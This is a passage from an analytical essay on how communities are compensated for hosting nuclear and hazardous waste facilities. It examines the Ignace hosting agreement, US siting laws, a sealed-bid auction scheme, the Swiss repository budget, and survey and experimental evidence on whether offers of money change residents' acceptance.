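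Ignace accepted in the contract that the payments compensate it for "reasonably foreseeable impacts", and it waived any right to further compensation in connection with the project. No payment in the schedule rises if the damage is greater. Most payments fall due on set dates or when the developer obtains its next licence. Apart from the roughly C$16 million that covers the township's costs of taking part, the money works mainly as an incentive. On its face, the waiver leaves the township to bear the cost of anything the two sides failed to foresee, though a court might read it narrowly after a serious accident.

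The fuel fee is 50 cents a bundle and makes up about 2% of the total, so the package barely changes with the amount of waste. This matters because NWMO kept the right to bring in more fuel, including fuel from future small reactors. It has to notify the township and consider its comments, but the agreement doesn't require new consent. If the extra fuel keeps the repository open longer, Ignace also receives its annual operating payment for the additional years, on top of the 50 cents a bundle.

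### What Ignace would have got for saying no

Ignace had negotiated payments in case the project went elsewhere. NWMO would pay the township C$5 million if the township left the process and C$8 million if NWMO left, for instance by failing to choose a site within four years after the township said yes. South Bruce, the rival municipality in southern Ontario, would receive C$4 million if it decided it was unwilling and C$8 million if it was willing but NWMO chose another site, according to Sarnia News Today's *South Bruce signs hosting agreement with NWMO* (2024).

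Paying a town that refuses is a good safeguard, because the town then gives up less money by saying no. But the Canadian payments were small. Ignace stood to get about 3% of the hosting total for refusing, and a town that agreed but was not chosen stood to get about 5%. In Sweden, the town that was not chosen was to get three times as much as the one that was, so the Canadian terms did far less to reduce the rivalry between candidates or the pressure on a poor town to agree.

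The contract also rewarded speed. NWMO owed C$1.5 million once Ignace completed its decision process, and another C$0.5 million if Ignace finished by the end of June 2024. The council voted on 10 July, missing the bonus. The C$1.5 million was due whatever the council decided, but the Township of Ignace (2024) announced its arrival in August as the first of "the Rewards of Willingness".

If any phase of the project starts late, NWMO pays the full annual amount for only the first year. For the next three years it pays only support costs and the cost of building work already under way, up to a limit, and after that the two sides have to renegotiate. NWMO can also terminate its agreement with Ignace in some circumstances. Ignace could then recover at most C$6 million for capital projects already begun and C$0.6 million for winding down, which would leave a large shortfall if the township had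 borrowed or hired staff in expectation of C$170 million.

So far the money has come years before any regulator will decide whether NWMO may build. In May 2026 the Township of Ignace (2026) announced that it had received all C$10 million of optional funding as a lump sum. The contract had called for written proposals with cost estimates, but the township asked NWMO to transfer the money so that it could invest some and put some into reserves, as NetNewsLedger's *Ignace receives $10M from NWMO hosting agreement for infrastructure and future growth* reports. NWMO has also submitted its first description of the project to the federal assessment agency, according to NWMO's *Regulatory process*, and that submission makes another C$4 million due.

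### What the township may say

In return, Ignace took on duties well beyond providing a site. Once it had declared itself willing, it had to support the project before regulators and, at NWMO's reasonable request, in public. It may not publish disparaging remarks about the project or NWMO, or any statement indicating that it no longer supports the project. It also may not back anyone, including its own residents, who argues that regulators should refuse a licence. The ban on critical statements continues after the agreement ends.

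The township may still tell government authorities what it reasonably believes to be true during a licensing process, including critical views, but this exception does not cover statements to local people or the press. It may also raise comments that NWMO has rejected on draft applications, though it cannot go to court over them. It keeps its ordinary power to decide planning applications on their merits. Residents did not sign the contract and remain free to object.

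If Ignace breaks these terms and does not fix the breach, NWMO can suspend every payment and deduct its losses. About three-quarters of the nominal total was scheduled for after 2033, so NWMO will have leverage over the township for decades. Eurajoki was less tightly bound to its developer. It dropped its safety argument after the companies commented on a draft, although no published clause required it to. Ignace agreed to its restrictions in a public contract, which is at least more honest, but future councils that receive the payments will also be bound by the duty of silence.

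A developer can reasonably want some clause like this, because it is committing large sums over decades and does not want to fund an opponent. But a promise not to obstruct construction would meet most of that concern and still let a council tell its residents that it has changed its mind.

### Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation: a yes to the next stage

The repository site lies in the traditional territory of Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, a community of about 1,100 people. In November 2024, its members voted yes to detailed environmental and technical studies, a narrower question than the one Ignace had answered. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation (2024) stated two days after the vote closed that the result "does not signify approval of the project".

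When NWMO selected the site later that month, Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation announced that the project would also need a decision under the Nation's own regulatory process, which is based on Anishinaabe law and values. The Government of Canada lists that process alongside the federal assessment and licensing. NWMO has committed to "participating" in it, which is weaker than promising to accept the result. But proceeding after a refusal would be hard to reconcile with NWMO's repeated statements that it needs a willing host.

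Ignace gave its full consent in 2024 and now relies mainly on its contract. Wabigoon Lake is withholding its approval until the studies are done, so it will know more when it decides and will still have bargaining power. Wabigoon Lake's timing is closer to Östhammar's late decision than to Eurajoki's early one.

Outsiders cannot tell what the Nation gets in return, because its hosting agreement is private. One payment has become public. NWO Newswatch's *NWMO makes ‘milestone payment’ to First Nation* describes an application form for an "Engagement and Education Payment" of C$145,000. To qualify, a person must have been a member between 14 October and 16 November 2024, the day the referendum closed.

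The article implies that each member receives this sum. If so, payments to 1,100 people would total about C$160 million, nearly as much as Ignace is to receive by 2105. A single regional news report is weak evidence for such a large figure. But if the figure is right, the form of the payment matters as much as the amount. Ignace's money goes to a council, and residents who move away lose any share in it, whereas a member of the Nation could spend C$145,000 anywhere. Cash paid to individuals is harder for local leaders to misspend. It also gives each voter a much more direct financial reason to accept the offer, although the reported condition for payment was membership, not how anyone had voted.

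Another First Nation, Eagle Lake, has neither an agreement nor a vote. It told the federal assessment agency that the site is in its territory as well as Wabigoon Lake's, and that it has asked for years to be recognised as a host. It went to court in December 2024, arguing that NWMO had never considered it as a host, and has since called for the assessment to be suspended, as The Narwhal reports. If Eagle Lake is right about its territory, NWMO has left out a community it should be paying, and paying Ignace more would not correct that.

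## How the amount is set

The amounts in Ignace and Eurajoki came out of bargaining, and their size depended on what each side could do if the talks failed. Ignace's contract states its total to the nearest hundred dollars but does not tie it to a measured harm. Eurajoki's negotiators started from the cost of an old people's home. Several US states wrote laws to structure this kind of bargaining. Other laws set the amount directly, and economists proposed an auction. In Switzerland, the nuclear companies included a figure in their cost estimates years before anyone negotiated.

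### Massachusetts: bargaining with an arbitrator in the background

The Massachusetts hazardous waste siting law of 1980 grew out of the ideas of Michael O'Hare, Lawrence Bacow and Debra Sanderson, set out in their 1983 book, *Facility Siting and Public Opposition*. They expected compensation both to win over neighbours and to improve planning. Suppose a site beside a housing estate saves a company €10 million in construction but does €15 million of harm to the residents. The company will choose that site unless it has to compensate them for the harm.

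Under the law, a company proposed a site and the town appointed a committee to negotiate mitigation and compensation. The city council then had to ratify the agreement. If the two sides could not agree, an arbitrator settled the dispute. The town had only limited grounds for excluding the facility, according to the National Academies chapter on siting.

The prospect of arbitration affects the price before an arbitrator is involved. Suppose both sides expect an arbitrator to award the town €8 million, and each would spend €0.5 million on the case. The town should accept any offer above €7.5 million, and the company should pay anything up to €8.5 million. They will settle near €8 million even if the residents would need €10 million to be no worse off. The settlement depends on the award both sides expect, so it equals the harm only if arbitrators measure harm well.

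No company had built a facility under the law by 1994, when Michael Wheeler reviewed it as a failure in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Part of the problem was that towns resisted the duty to negotiate and questioned whether the state needed the proposed facilities at all, as Bingham (1985) had already noted in *Prospects for Negotiation of Hazardous Waste Siting Disputes*. Massachusetts left that question to the market, so a town had to discuss terms with a company whose project it might consider pointless, and a higher offer would not answer that objection. The law also gave neighbouring towns no guaranteed place in the talks, although they might share the risk.

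Rhode Island passed a similar law in 1982 but had the state approve the permit before local talks began, which settled whether the facility was needed. The Antonelli Company, an electroplating firm, got a permit for a treatment and storage facility that November and reached an agreement with its host 90 days later. The firm promised fire-fighting equipment, landscaping, agreed lorry routes and an independent consultant to monitor the site every year. It also limited waste from other companies to 40% of the volume.

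Few of these terms were cash payments to the town. Bingham advised against starting with money and recommended asking residents what problems they expected before asking what they would accept. But the two sides did not agree on house prices, and the committee signed despite extensive local opposition because it thought it could not get better terms. The firm had not yet built the facility when Bingham wrote. The case is better evidence that the two sides could reach terms than that the terms satisfied residents.

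### Wisconsin: what 24 landfills paid

Wisconsin let its towns choose whether to negotiate. A town that negotiated kept the land-use rules it had 15 months before the developer's proposal, but if it declined, the state's decision overrode those rules. The 15-month cut-off stopped towns from passing new restrictions just to improve their bargaining position. Communities within a set distance of the site could join the talks on the same terms as the host, and every community on the negotiating committee had to ratify the result.

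Towns therefore had something to lose by refusing to negotiate and something to trade if they took part. These incentives, with arbitration as a fallback, produced the 46 landfill agreements mentioned earlier. Wisconsin's landfills were probably also easier for towns to accept than the new hazardous waste plants Massachusetts was trying to place, so better drafting alone may not explain the difference in results. Most people know what an ordinary landfill is like, and some of the Wisconsin cases were expansions of landfills the host already had.

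Himmelberger and Ratick (1991), in *Compensation for Risks*, analysed the agreements for 24 Wisconsin landfills to see what went with higher payments. They adjusted each payment for the landfill's capacity, so that a large site would not look generous merely because it was large. Three things were associated with a higher adjusted payment:

- a larger share of the landfill's capacity reserved for the host's own waste
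- a higher percentage of people in poverty in the host area
- public ownership of a landfill that took municipal waste

A simple theory of bargaining would not predict the results for the host's size and wealth. Payments rose with poverty, though they should have fallen if poor communities settle for less. Payments had no statistically significant link to the host's per-capita income, population, population density or level of education. The finding about the host's own waste is also odd, because a community that mainly buries its own rubbish does less for outsiders and might be expected to receive less.

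The poverty result deserves some caution because the analysis tested 11 possible explanations on only 24 landfills, and one could easily look important by chance. It is strange that poverty mattered when average income did not. A sample this small could also miss a real effect of population. Every landfill in the study had reached an agreement, so the results can't show whether developers picked poor areas or whether the higher payments were enough to cover the harm. They do count against the claim that poor hosts in Wisconsin were always paid the least.

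### An auction among three towns

A negotiated price depends partly on the negotiators' skill and patience. In the 1980s the economists Howard Kunreuther and Paul Kleindorfer proposed a sealed-bid auction instead. Each town submits the sum it would need to host the facility. The lowest bidder becomes the host and receives its bid. Every other town pays its own bid divided by the number of losing towns.

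The losing towns pay because they get to use a facility located in another town. Each of the *n* − 1 losers pays 1/(*n* − 1) of its bid, and no losing bid is lower than the winning one, so their payments always add up to at least the winning bid, which is what the host receives.

For example, three towns, Ash, Birch and Cedar, might be willing to accept the facility for €4 million, €7 million and €10 million. If all of them bid honestly, Ash hosts because it needs the least compensation, and it receives €4 million. Birch pays €3.5 million and Cedar pays €5 million. These payments total €8.5 million, which leaves €4.5 million for the organiser to return or spend.

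The towns can gain by bidding dishonestly, though. If Ash bids honestly, it only breaks even, since it receives €4 million for a burden it values at €4 million. If it guessed that Birch would bid €7 million, it could bid just under that and gain almost €3 million. Birch and Cedar, by contrast, have a reason to bid less than their true burdens. If Birch bid just above €4 million, it would still lose the auction, and its bill would fall from €3.5 million to about €2 million.

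These guesses can go wrong. Suppose Ash raises its bid to €6 million while Birch, expecting Ash to bid €4 million or less, cuts its own to €4.2 million. Birch then becomes the host, receives €4.2 million for a burden of €7 million, and ends up €2.8 million worse off. The burden is also €3 million greater than it would have been in Ash.

A cautious town that knows nothing about its rivals can choose the bid that leaves it equally well off whether it wins or loses. A bid of *b* leaves Birch with *b* − 7 if it hosts and −*b*/2 if it loses. The two are equal when *b* is two-thirds of 7, or about €4.67 million. With *n* towns, the cautious bid is (*n* − 1)/*n* of the town's true figure.

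| Town | Would accept for | Result of honest bids | Cautious bid | Result of cautious bids | Net position with cautious bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | €4 million | Hosts, receives €4 million | €2.67 million | Hosts, receives €2.67 million | −€1.33 million |
| Birch | €7 million | Pays €3.5 million | €4.67 million | Pays €2.33 million | −€2.33 million |
| Cedar | €10 million | Pays €5 million | €6.67 million | Pays €3.33 million | −€3.33 million |

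When every town bids cautiously, each understates its price by the same proportion, so Ash still bids lowest and the facility still goes where people mind it least, which is the auction's main attraction. But Ash now receives €1.33 million less than it needs. The organiser could cover this shortfall with part of the €3 million surplus, but the towns would change their bids if they knew this in advance.

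Another remedy is to pay the host the second-lowest bid. Ash would then receive €7 million however low it bid, so it would gain nothing by misstating its price. If the developer paid the money and the losers paid nothing, all three towns would do best to bid honestly, provided they did not collude. The developer would pay €3 million more than Ash's minimum in return for honest bids.

A larger difficulty is that in Kunreuther and Kleindorfer's version, the losing towns have to pay. Cedar would owe €5 million for having honestly said that it did not want the facility. No town would volunteer for such an auction, so a government would have to force towns to take part, which the vetoes in Finland and Sweden exist to prevent. Sweden's two candidates instead arranged for most of the money to go to the town that lost. The auction fits best where several towns already have to deal with shared waste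 and cannot opt out.

The auction also tends to pick the poorest town, which is the environmental-justice concern raised earlier. Suppose each of the three towns has 1,000 residents and the facility would do the same physical harm in each. Ash's bid is then €4,000 per resident and Cedar's is €10,000. A person in debt may accept €4,000 for a risk that a well-off person would refuse for €8,000, because the money makes more difference to the person in debt.

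But a low bid can have other causes. A village of 400 people who each want €10,000 would also bid €4 million, and placing the facility there would expose fewer people. Residents may also bid low because they know the industry well, or because nobody has told them about the risk. The organiser sees only the bid, so before the bidding starts, somebody else has to check the site's safety and what residents know.

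### Fees and sums fixed in law

A legislature can set the amount by law instead of leaving it to negotiation or bidding. New Jersey guarantees any community that hosts a waste disposal site at least $1 per ton of landfilled waste and lets it negotiate for more, according to *Too Little Too Late?*, a study by the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours market-based policy. Massachusetts offered towns the same rate in 1975.

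A legal minimum of $1 per ton is easy to check, since a landfill that takes 300,000 tons a year owes its host at least $300,000. A host with inexperienced negotiators still gets that much, so the minimum is most useful to the communities that would negotiate the worst deals. Unlike a lump sum, the payment also grows if the operator brings in more waste.

Tonnage is a poor measure of harm. A ton of rubble and a ton of household refuse earn the host the same $1 fee, although the refuse smells, attracts pests and can pollute groundwater. The number of neighbours doesn't affect the fee either, so $300,000 is worth $300 a head to a village of 1,000 and $10 a head to a town of 30,000. A host that relies on the fee also has a reason to want more waste. If recycling halves the deliveries, its fee income halves, but the landfill is still there. Once the landfill is full, the fee stops, but the operator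 or the public still has to look after the buried waste.

The US Congress offered states both open-ended and fixed compensation for hosting spent nuclear fuel. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 created an unlimited fund to mitigate a repository's impact on the host state. Congressional staff described the fund to researchers as a large carrot, with the president's power to choose a site as the stick. Payments could have risen with the damage, but a state could not know what it would get until it had argued its case.

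The 1987 amendments added a schedule of payments for a state or tribe that signed a benefits agreement.

| Stage | Repository | Temporary storage facility |
|---|---|---|
| Each year before the first spent fuel arrives | $10 million | $5 million |
| When the first spent fuel arrives | $20 million | $10 million |
| Each year afterwards until closure | $20 million | $10 million |

These amounts were certain, but they didn't depend on the quantity of waste, the number of people nearby or any estimate of harm. Nevada had about 1.2 million residents in 1990, so $10 million a year came to roughly $8 each. At 3% annual inflation, a fixed payment of $20 million would also lose half its purchasing power in about 24 years, well within the working life of a repository.

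In effect, Congress made a single offer for Nevada's right to disapprove the site and could not learn whether the price was too low or whether the state would have refused any price. In an auction or a negotiation, a refusal can lead to a better offer, but a price set by statute stays the same until the legislature changes it.

### Switzerland: a budget before the talks

Swiss waste companies set money aside for a host region long before they knew which region it would be. Their cost studies included CHF 300 million for a region with a low- and intermediate-level waste repository and CHF 500 million for one with a high-level waste repository. Bundesrat's *Auswirkungen eines geologischen Tiefenlagers* (2015), a Swiss federal government report, gives the total as about CHF 800 million. The companies paid into the national waste disposal fund towards this amount, but no law required the provision,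 and the money was not legally reserved for host communities.

The Swiss federal government considered writing the payments into law but decided against it because it found hardly any criteria for setting the amount. The law on damages did not help, since the payments were not meant to compensate for damage. The government also looked at motorways, railways, airports, power lines, pipelines and military sites, and found none where the host community received a payment of this kind. It therefore left the amount to negotiation.

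Nuclear sites were the exception and offered several models. In the 1970s, Gösgen's operator made a tax-sharing agreement with ten municipalities whose centres lay within 4 kilometres of the reactor. Near the Beznau reactors, a regional fund received up to CHF 3 million a year. The waste store at Würenlingen makes inflation-adjusted payments to its host and four neighbours, with one third allotted to the site and two thirds to the region. These rules show how to divide a sum by distance, but the Bundesrat report does not use any of them to calculate the total for a repository.

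In their 2016 cost study, the companies assigned the CHF 800 million in payments a probability of 50%, which reduced the provision to CHF 400 million. Switzerland plans only one site for both kinds of waste, so the outcomes can't average out as they do across an insurer's thousands of policies. If the region received the full CHF 800 million, a fund holding only the expected value would be CHF 400 million short.

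In April 2018 the federal environment and energy ministry ordered the companies to count the full CHF 800 million. They appealed, arguing that the ministry had no authority to set disposal costs, and the Federal Supreme Court agreed in February 2020. The commission that runs the fund then put total disposal costs at CHF 20.077 billion and, as in 2016, counted CHF 400 million for the payments, about 2% of the total, according to *Faktenblatt Abgeltungen im Sachplan geologische Tiefenlager*, a fact sheet from the federal energy office (Bundesamt für Energie). The office stressed that this did not settle what the region would receive and that the next cost study, in 2021, would reassess the payments.

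So the CHF 800 million is best read as an old budget figure, not an offer. It may still influence the talks, because the region's negotiators can point out that the companies once planned to pay that much, and the companies can treat it as a ceiling. Either way, the talks are likely to center on a number that nobody based on an estimate of harm.

The planned rules for the negotiations are more developed than the amount itself. They distinguish payment for helping with a national task from compensation for negative effects. The host region must demonstrate a negative effect before claiming compensation, so it cannot claim for effects that remain uncertain. For the main payment, the companies and the cantons may each send up to five negotiators, and the municipalities up to six. The contract takes effect only if the parties approve it within two years, including 60% of the municipalities in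 the region and 60% of those with repository buildings on their land.

That vote covers only the money. Swiss municipalities and cantons cannot veto the site, and neither the talks nor the payments may influence the government's decision on it. A municipality could therefore reject the contract and still get the repository. The companies have no legal duty to pay, but they face political pressure to do so. The Bundesrat report observed that operators in effect have to pay once they have found a site.

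Talks drew near after September 2022, when the companies' waste agency, Nagra, named Nördlich Lägern, an area north-west of Zürich. In January 2023, swissnuclear's *Die Kraftwerksbetreiber nehmen das Gespräch mit den Standortgemeinden und -kantonen auf* (2023) announced the companies' first conversations and said the outcome was open. Zürcher Unterländer's *Abgeltungsverträge für das Tiefenlager sollen bis 2026 stehen* reported that the aim that year was to have contracts in place by 2026.

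In September 2026 the energy minister, Albert Rösti, told more than 400 people near the site that the region should receive something for its service. *Atomendlager*, watson's account of the meeting, gives no amount and mentions no signed contract. German officials across the border also want a share for their residents. Rösti expects the government to decide on the site in 2030 and a national vote to follow in about 2033. The companies owe nothing until the licence is final, so the region will probably not be paid before then.

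### Harm that is uncertain, delayed or refused a price

The National Academies chapter pointed out that bargaining over compensation requires people to define a facility's long-term effects before it exists. An auction requires each town to do the same, and a formula requires it of the legislature, but none of these methods provides the knowledge needed to do it.

If a facility has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would do CHF 10 billion of damage, the expected loss is CHF 10 million. By that calculation, CHF 10 million is a fair payment to the host town, but it would cover only a thousandth of the damage if the accident happened. The 1 in 1,000 figure is also only an estimate. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the fair payment is CHF 100 million, and decades without an accident would be compatible with either probability.

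Switzerland deals with this partly by leaving nuclear accidents to liability law. An operator's liability for nuclear damage has no upper limit, and in 2015 the law required cover of CHF 1 billion. In the CHF 10 billion accident, victims would have depended on the operator's own assets for most of the rest. But this is still better than asking a town to guess the cost of an accident in advance and accept a single payment.

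When harm would come long after the payment, the amount depends heavily on the interest rate used to discount it. The Swiss repository is due to close in 2125, according to dpa-AFX's *Schweizer Bericht* (2026). At 3% a year, CHF 100 million of harm in 2125 is worth about CHF 5.4 million in 2026. At 1% it is worth about CHF 37 million. The usual defence of such discounting, that CHF 5.4 million invested today at 3% would grow to CHF 100 million by 2125, holds only if somebody invests the money and nobody spends it for 99 years. If the region spends it on a sports hall, residents in 2125 will bear the harm with no fund to compensate them. The 2015 Swiss report suggested a foundation that would keep part of the payment until after the repository stopped taking waste.

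Some people will not name a price. When developers of the Grayrocks dam in Wyoming offered to pay opponents for their water rights, farmers and environmentalists rejected the offers as bribes. The farmers wanted water for irrigation, and the environmentalists wanted to protect the habitat of the endangered whooping crane. Bingham recounts that the project went ahead only after the state had obtained a guaranteed minimum flow in the river and an independent trust fund, whose money went to protecting the habitat rather than to the opponents.

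A single figure for a town does not show that some residents would refuse any sum. If 950 of Ash's 1,000 residents would accept the facility for their share of €4 million and 50 would not accept it for any amount, the council can still bid €4 million. The 50 receive the same €4,000 as everyone else, although they never agreed to the facility.

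## How residents respond to offers of money

Some residents refuse any sum, and surveys have often found that offering money makes people less willing to accept a facility. Offers of personal payment had this effect in Switzerland and Germany. These findings contradict most models of siting, in which a payment makes a facility more acceptable to residents who would not refuse every sum, or at worst changes nothing. Votes on real projects have not always matched the surveys, so it matters whether a result comes from an interview or a ballot.

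### The Wolfenschiessen survey

In 1993 the Swiss waste agency Nagra had four candidate sites for a repository for low- and intermediate-level waste. One was under the Wellenberg, a mountain in Wolfenschiessen, a largely agricultural municipality in the small canton of Nidwalden. That year the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee had a survey firm interview more than 500 people at home, about 300 of them in Wolfenschiessen.

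Interviewers first asked respondents whether they would accept the repository in their own community, and about half said yes. They then repeated the question, adding that parliament had decided to compensate every resident of the host community. The sum varied between respondents, from roughly $2,200 to $6,500 per person per year. Acceptance fell to about a quarter, as Frey and Oberholzer-Gee reported in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). It was no higher among people offered larger sums. When interviewers raised the offer for people who had refused, almost nobody changed their mind.

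The drop is striking, but the same people answered both questions, one after the other. Someone who had just agreed out of duty may have felt embarrassed to agree again for cash. A stronger design would have put each question to a separate, randomly chosen group. Also, no one in the survey gave up real money by saying no.

### Why an offer could backfire

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained the fall as crowding out. The idea goes back to Richard Titmuss, who claimed in 1970 that paying blood donors undermines their sense of civic duty. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow both assumed, in discussing this claim, that the effect of a payment adds to the effect of altruism. If they were right, a payment could never reduce the supply of blood, or the number of people willing to live near a repository.

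Suppose a resident puts the burden of a repository at €3,000 a year, and her sense of duty is strong enough to outweigh a burden of €3,500. She accepts without payment. If money adds to her sense of duty, an offer of €2,000 a year makes her still more willing. But if the offer turns a civic question into a commercial one and her sense of duty disappears, she refuses because €2,000 is less than the €3,000 burden.

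She could also refuse with her sense of duty intact. If the offer makes her suspect the facility is more dangerous than she thought, she may raise her estimate of the burden to €6,000, which is more than duty and money together can outweigh. Or she may think the offer is a bribe, or be holding out for a better one. The effect of a larger offer should depend on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Why she refuses | Likely effect of a larger offer |
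|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Money has displaced her sense of duty | Wins her back once it exceeds the burden |
| Risk signal | The offer suggests a hidden danger | May alarm her further |
| Bribe | Taking the money would feel corrupt | Little effect, or a firmer refusal |
| Bargaining | She expects a better offer | Wins her back if it is high enough |

The raised offers in Wolfenschiessen failed, which is evidence against the idea that residents were holding out for more money. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee also asked respondents whether they saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk, and few did. This is some evidence that residents didn't take the payment as a sign of danger, though people don't always know what has made them uneasy.

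Crowding out and the feeling of being bribed are harder to tell apart. *Fairness and Competence in Democratic Decisions* (Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey, 1997) reports that more than a third of Wolfenschiessen's citizens agreed that accepting the waste was a "national duty", so there was a civic motive for money to displace. But if losing that motive fully explained the response, $6,500 a year should have won over noticeably more people than $2,200. Support was about the same at both amounts, which fits a moral objection to the money itself at least as well.

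### What the town and the canton voted for

In June 1994, about a year after the survey, the citizens of Wolfenschiessen approved the repository, and that November they approved the necessary zoning changes. In a cantonal referendum in 1995, 55.3% of the municipality's voters supported the repository, on a turnout of almost 90%. Residents had apparently turned against it when interviewers mentioned money, but they voted for it after the developer had promised the municipality compensation.

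Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, writing with Reiner Eichenberger, called this pattern a "compensation cycle". Support falls when money first comes up, because residents find the offer immoral. As the debate goes on, they realize what they would lose by refusing, reconsider their moral objection and gradually come to see the payment as acceptable. On this account, the 1993 interviews took place when support in the town was near its lowest.

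The account is plausible, but it relies heavily on one town, and other differences could explain the change. The survey offered cash to individuals, while the real compensation was for the municipality. The 55% who voted yes are also close to the half who had told interviewers they would accept the repository without compensation. The payment may have made no difference, but nobody can tell because Wolfenschiessen never voted on a repository without compensation. The votes do show that an offer of compensation does not always turn most of a town against a project.

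The canton of Nidwalden was less willing. Opponents had won it a veto, and in 1995, 52% of its voters rejected the repository. *Technical safety vs. public involvement?* (2010), a Swiss case study of the project, reports that opposition was above 60% in the neighbouring municipalities of Dallenwil and Oberdorf and in Stans, the cantonal capital. Dallenwil expected traffic and construction noise, but Nagra, the developer, had offered it no money and hardly consulted it. Engelberg, which borders Wolfenschiessen but belongs to another canton, had no vote. The group Nagra offered to pay was much smaller than the group that felt exposed.

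Because the result was close, Nagra and the cantonal government tried again. They made several changes:

- The waste would be monitored and retrievable.
- Voters would decide on an exploratory tunnel first, not on a licence for the whole repository.
- A committee of experts with differing views would advise the canton.
- Compensation would go to every municipality in Nidwalden and to Engelberg, although Wolfenschiessen would still receive far more than the others.

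In 2002 the canton rejected the new project by a larger margin, with 57.5% against, and the project ended. Wolfenschiessen again voted in favour, with 55.6% support, but Dallenwil voted 62.9% against despite the promise of money.

In a 2007 postal survey that drew 532 replies, researchers asked residents how they had voted. Only 6% of those who had voted no in 1995 said they had switched to yes in 2002, and 3% said they had gone the other way. Switching on that scale would have slightly reduced the no vote, but it grew by more than five points. Some people may have misremembered, or supporters may have been more likely to return the questionnaire. The case study suggests that opponents got their voters to the polls more successfully.

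The changes came as a package, so the effect of the wider payments cannot be isolated from the vote. Whatever their effect, it was too small to offset the resentment left from the first attempt. Some residents were offended by the second vote because they had already decided the matter. One opponent told the researchers in 2006 about privately reconsidering but being unable to say so in public, because friends and business contacts would not understand. An offer of money also had to overcome that social pressure in a canton of 40,000 people.

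### Nevada and Nebraska: money that changed little

In a survey about the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, offering people money did not reduce their support, but did not significantly increase it either. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, questioned 1,001 Nevadans and a national sample of 1,201 people. They compared two models of how people decide. In a benefit-cost model, residents weigh the money against the harm, so a large enough payment should win them over. In a risk-perception model, the decision depends mainly on how serious the risk seems and whom people trust to manage it.

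The answers favoured the risk-perception model. Nevadans' willingness to accept the repository depended especially on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. Offers of an annual rebate of $1,000, $3,000 or $5,000 did not significantly reduce opposition. Congress first offered Nevada annual payments of only about $8 per resident, less than a hundredth of the smallest rebate, so the state's refusal to sign a benefits agreement was probably not about the amount.

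A statistically insignificant result does not prove that the money had no effect, and it is not evidence of crowding out, which requires support to fall. Nevadans may have had little sense of duty for the money to displace. Congress had singled out their state, which had no nuclear power plants, whereas Swiss voters had decided against abandoning nuclear energy in a 1990 referendum. Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey found that people who had backed nuclear energy in that referendum were more inclined to accept a repository in their own town.

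Nebraska residents faced a real decision, unlike the hypothetical one in Nevada. The developer of a low-level radioactive waste site offered a comprehensive compensation package, and the GAO concluded in 1991 that the technical study of the site had been done correctly. Voters in McCulley, the township chosen to host the site, still passed rules banning the storage of radioactive material. As in Nevada, the compensation was for a site that others had already picked.

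### A randomised experiment with power lines

The largest experiment on the question concerns power lines, a much milder hazard. Germany needs new high-voltage lines to carry electricity from north to south, but many people who support renewable energy oppose a line near their home. Simora (2017), in *The Effect of Financial Compensation on the Acceptance of Power Lines*, surveyed about 10,000 households to test whether payment would increase acceptance. Each respondent voted in a hypothetical referendum on an overhead line in their immediate vicinity.

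Simora randomly assigned respondents to one of three groups. People in the control group heard nothing about money. In the community group, the municipality would receive €100, €250 or €500 a year for each household and would have to spend it on nature conservation and landscape care, as German law requires. In the household group, each household would receive one of those sums directly. Each person voted only once, whereas residents in Wolfenschiessen were asked first without an offer of money and then with one. The analysis covers 6,568 people.

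| Offer | Voted for the line |
|---|---|
| No payment | 66.8% |
| €100 per household to the community | 64.7% |
| €250 per household to the community | 64.6% |
| €500 per household to the community | 67.7% |
| €100 to each household | 62.0% |
| €250 to each household | 61.4% |
| €500 to each household | 64.4% |

None of the community payments had a statistically significant effect. After adjusting for respondents' circumstances, Simora estimated that paying households €100 lowered support by 4.2 percentage points and paying them €250 lowered it by 5.1 points. The €500 payment had no significant effect. Support may recover once a personal payment is large enough, as in the crowding-out example, but the effects of the three sums differ too little to confirm this.

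These falls are far smaller than the one in Wolfenschiessen, and more than 60% of people in every group still voted for the line. They also depend somewhat on who is included. When Simora left out city dwellers, who are unlikely to face such a line, none of the household payments had a significant effect. When he left out everyone who was unsure how they would really vote, the negative effects grew slightly. The experiment is good evidence that modest personal payments don't raise support, but weaker evidence that they lower it among the people most likely to live beside a line.

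Simora then asked the people in the paid groups who had voted no to choose their reasons from a list. More than half said they did not want the landscape spoiled. About 37% said the payment suggested that the line would have negative consequences, and only 10% said it was too low. The 37% figure makes it plausible again that people take an offer of money as a sign of risk, although few people in Wolfenschiessen had said they did.

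But the idea that people took payment as a sign of risk can't easily explain why only the household payments lowered support. Opponents in the community group were about as likely as those in the household group to say that the payment suggested harm. Offering money to people personally seems to have mattered in itself, and a reasonable explanation is that it weakened their civic motivation. Simora concluded that the experiment could not fully separate the two explanations. People also chose their reasons from a list after they had voted, so some may have picked one that sounded respectable.

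### Evidence that payments can help

Money did help in at least one experiment. Simora describes a study by Cohen and colleagues (2016), which found that payments to communities slightly raised acceptance of power lines in most of the 27 EU countries it covered. Acceptance fell in Germany, but fewer than 100 people there were shown each offer.

In a more recent experiment on nuclear waste, *Nuclear waste in my backyard*, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022) found that people were less willing to accept nuclear power when it came with the prospect of a repository nearby. They interpreted part of this reluctance as free riding, meaning that people want the electricity but not their share of the burdens. Economic incentives reduced the free riding. Another version of the paper describes the tested arrangement as a local referendum combined with payments to the local population, and concludes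 that it could solve the problem of local opposition.

Combining payment with a vote may explain why the result differs from Nevada's, since money is less likely to feel like a bribe when residents can reject the project. The choice was hypothetical, though. Recent council decisions don't establish whether offers of money increase support either. Ignace said yes and Lincolnshire withdrew, both with money on offer, but neither can be compared with a similar community that was offered none.

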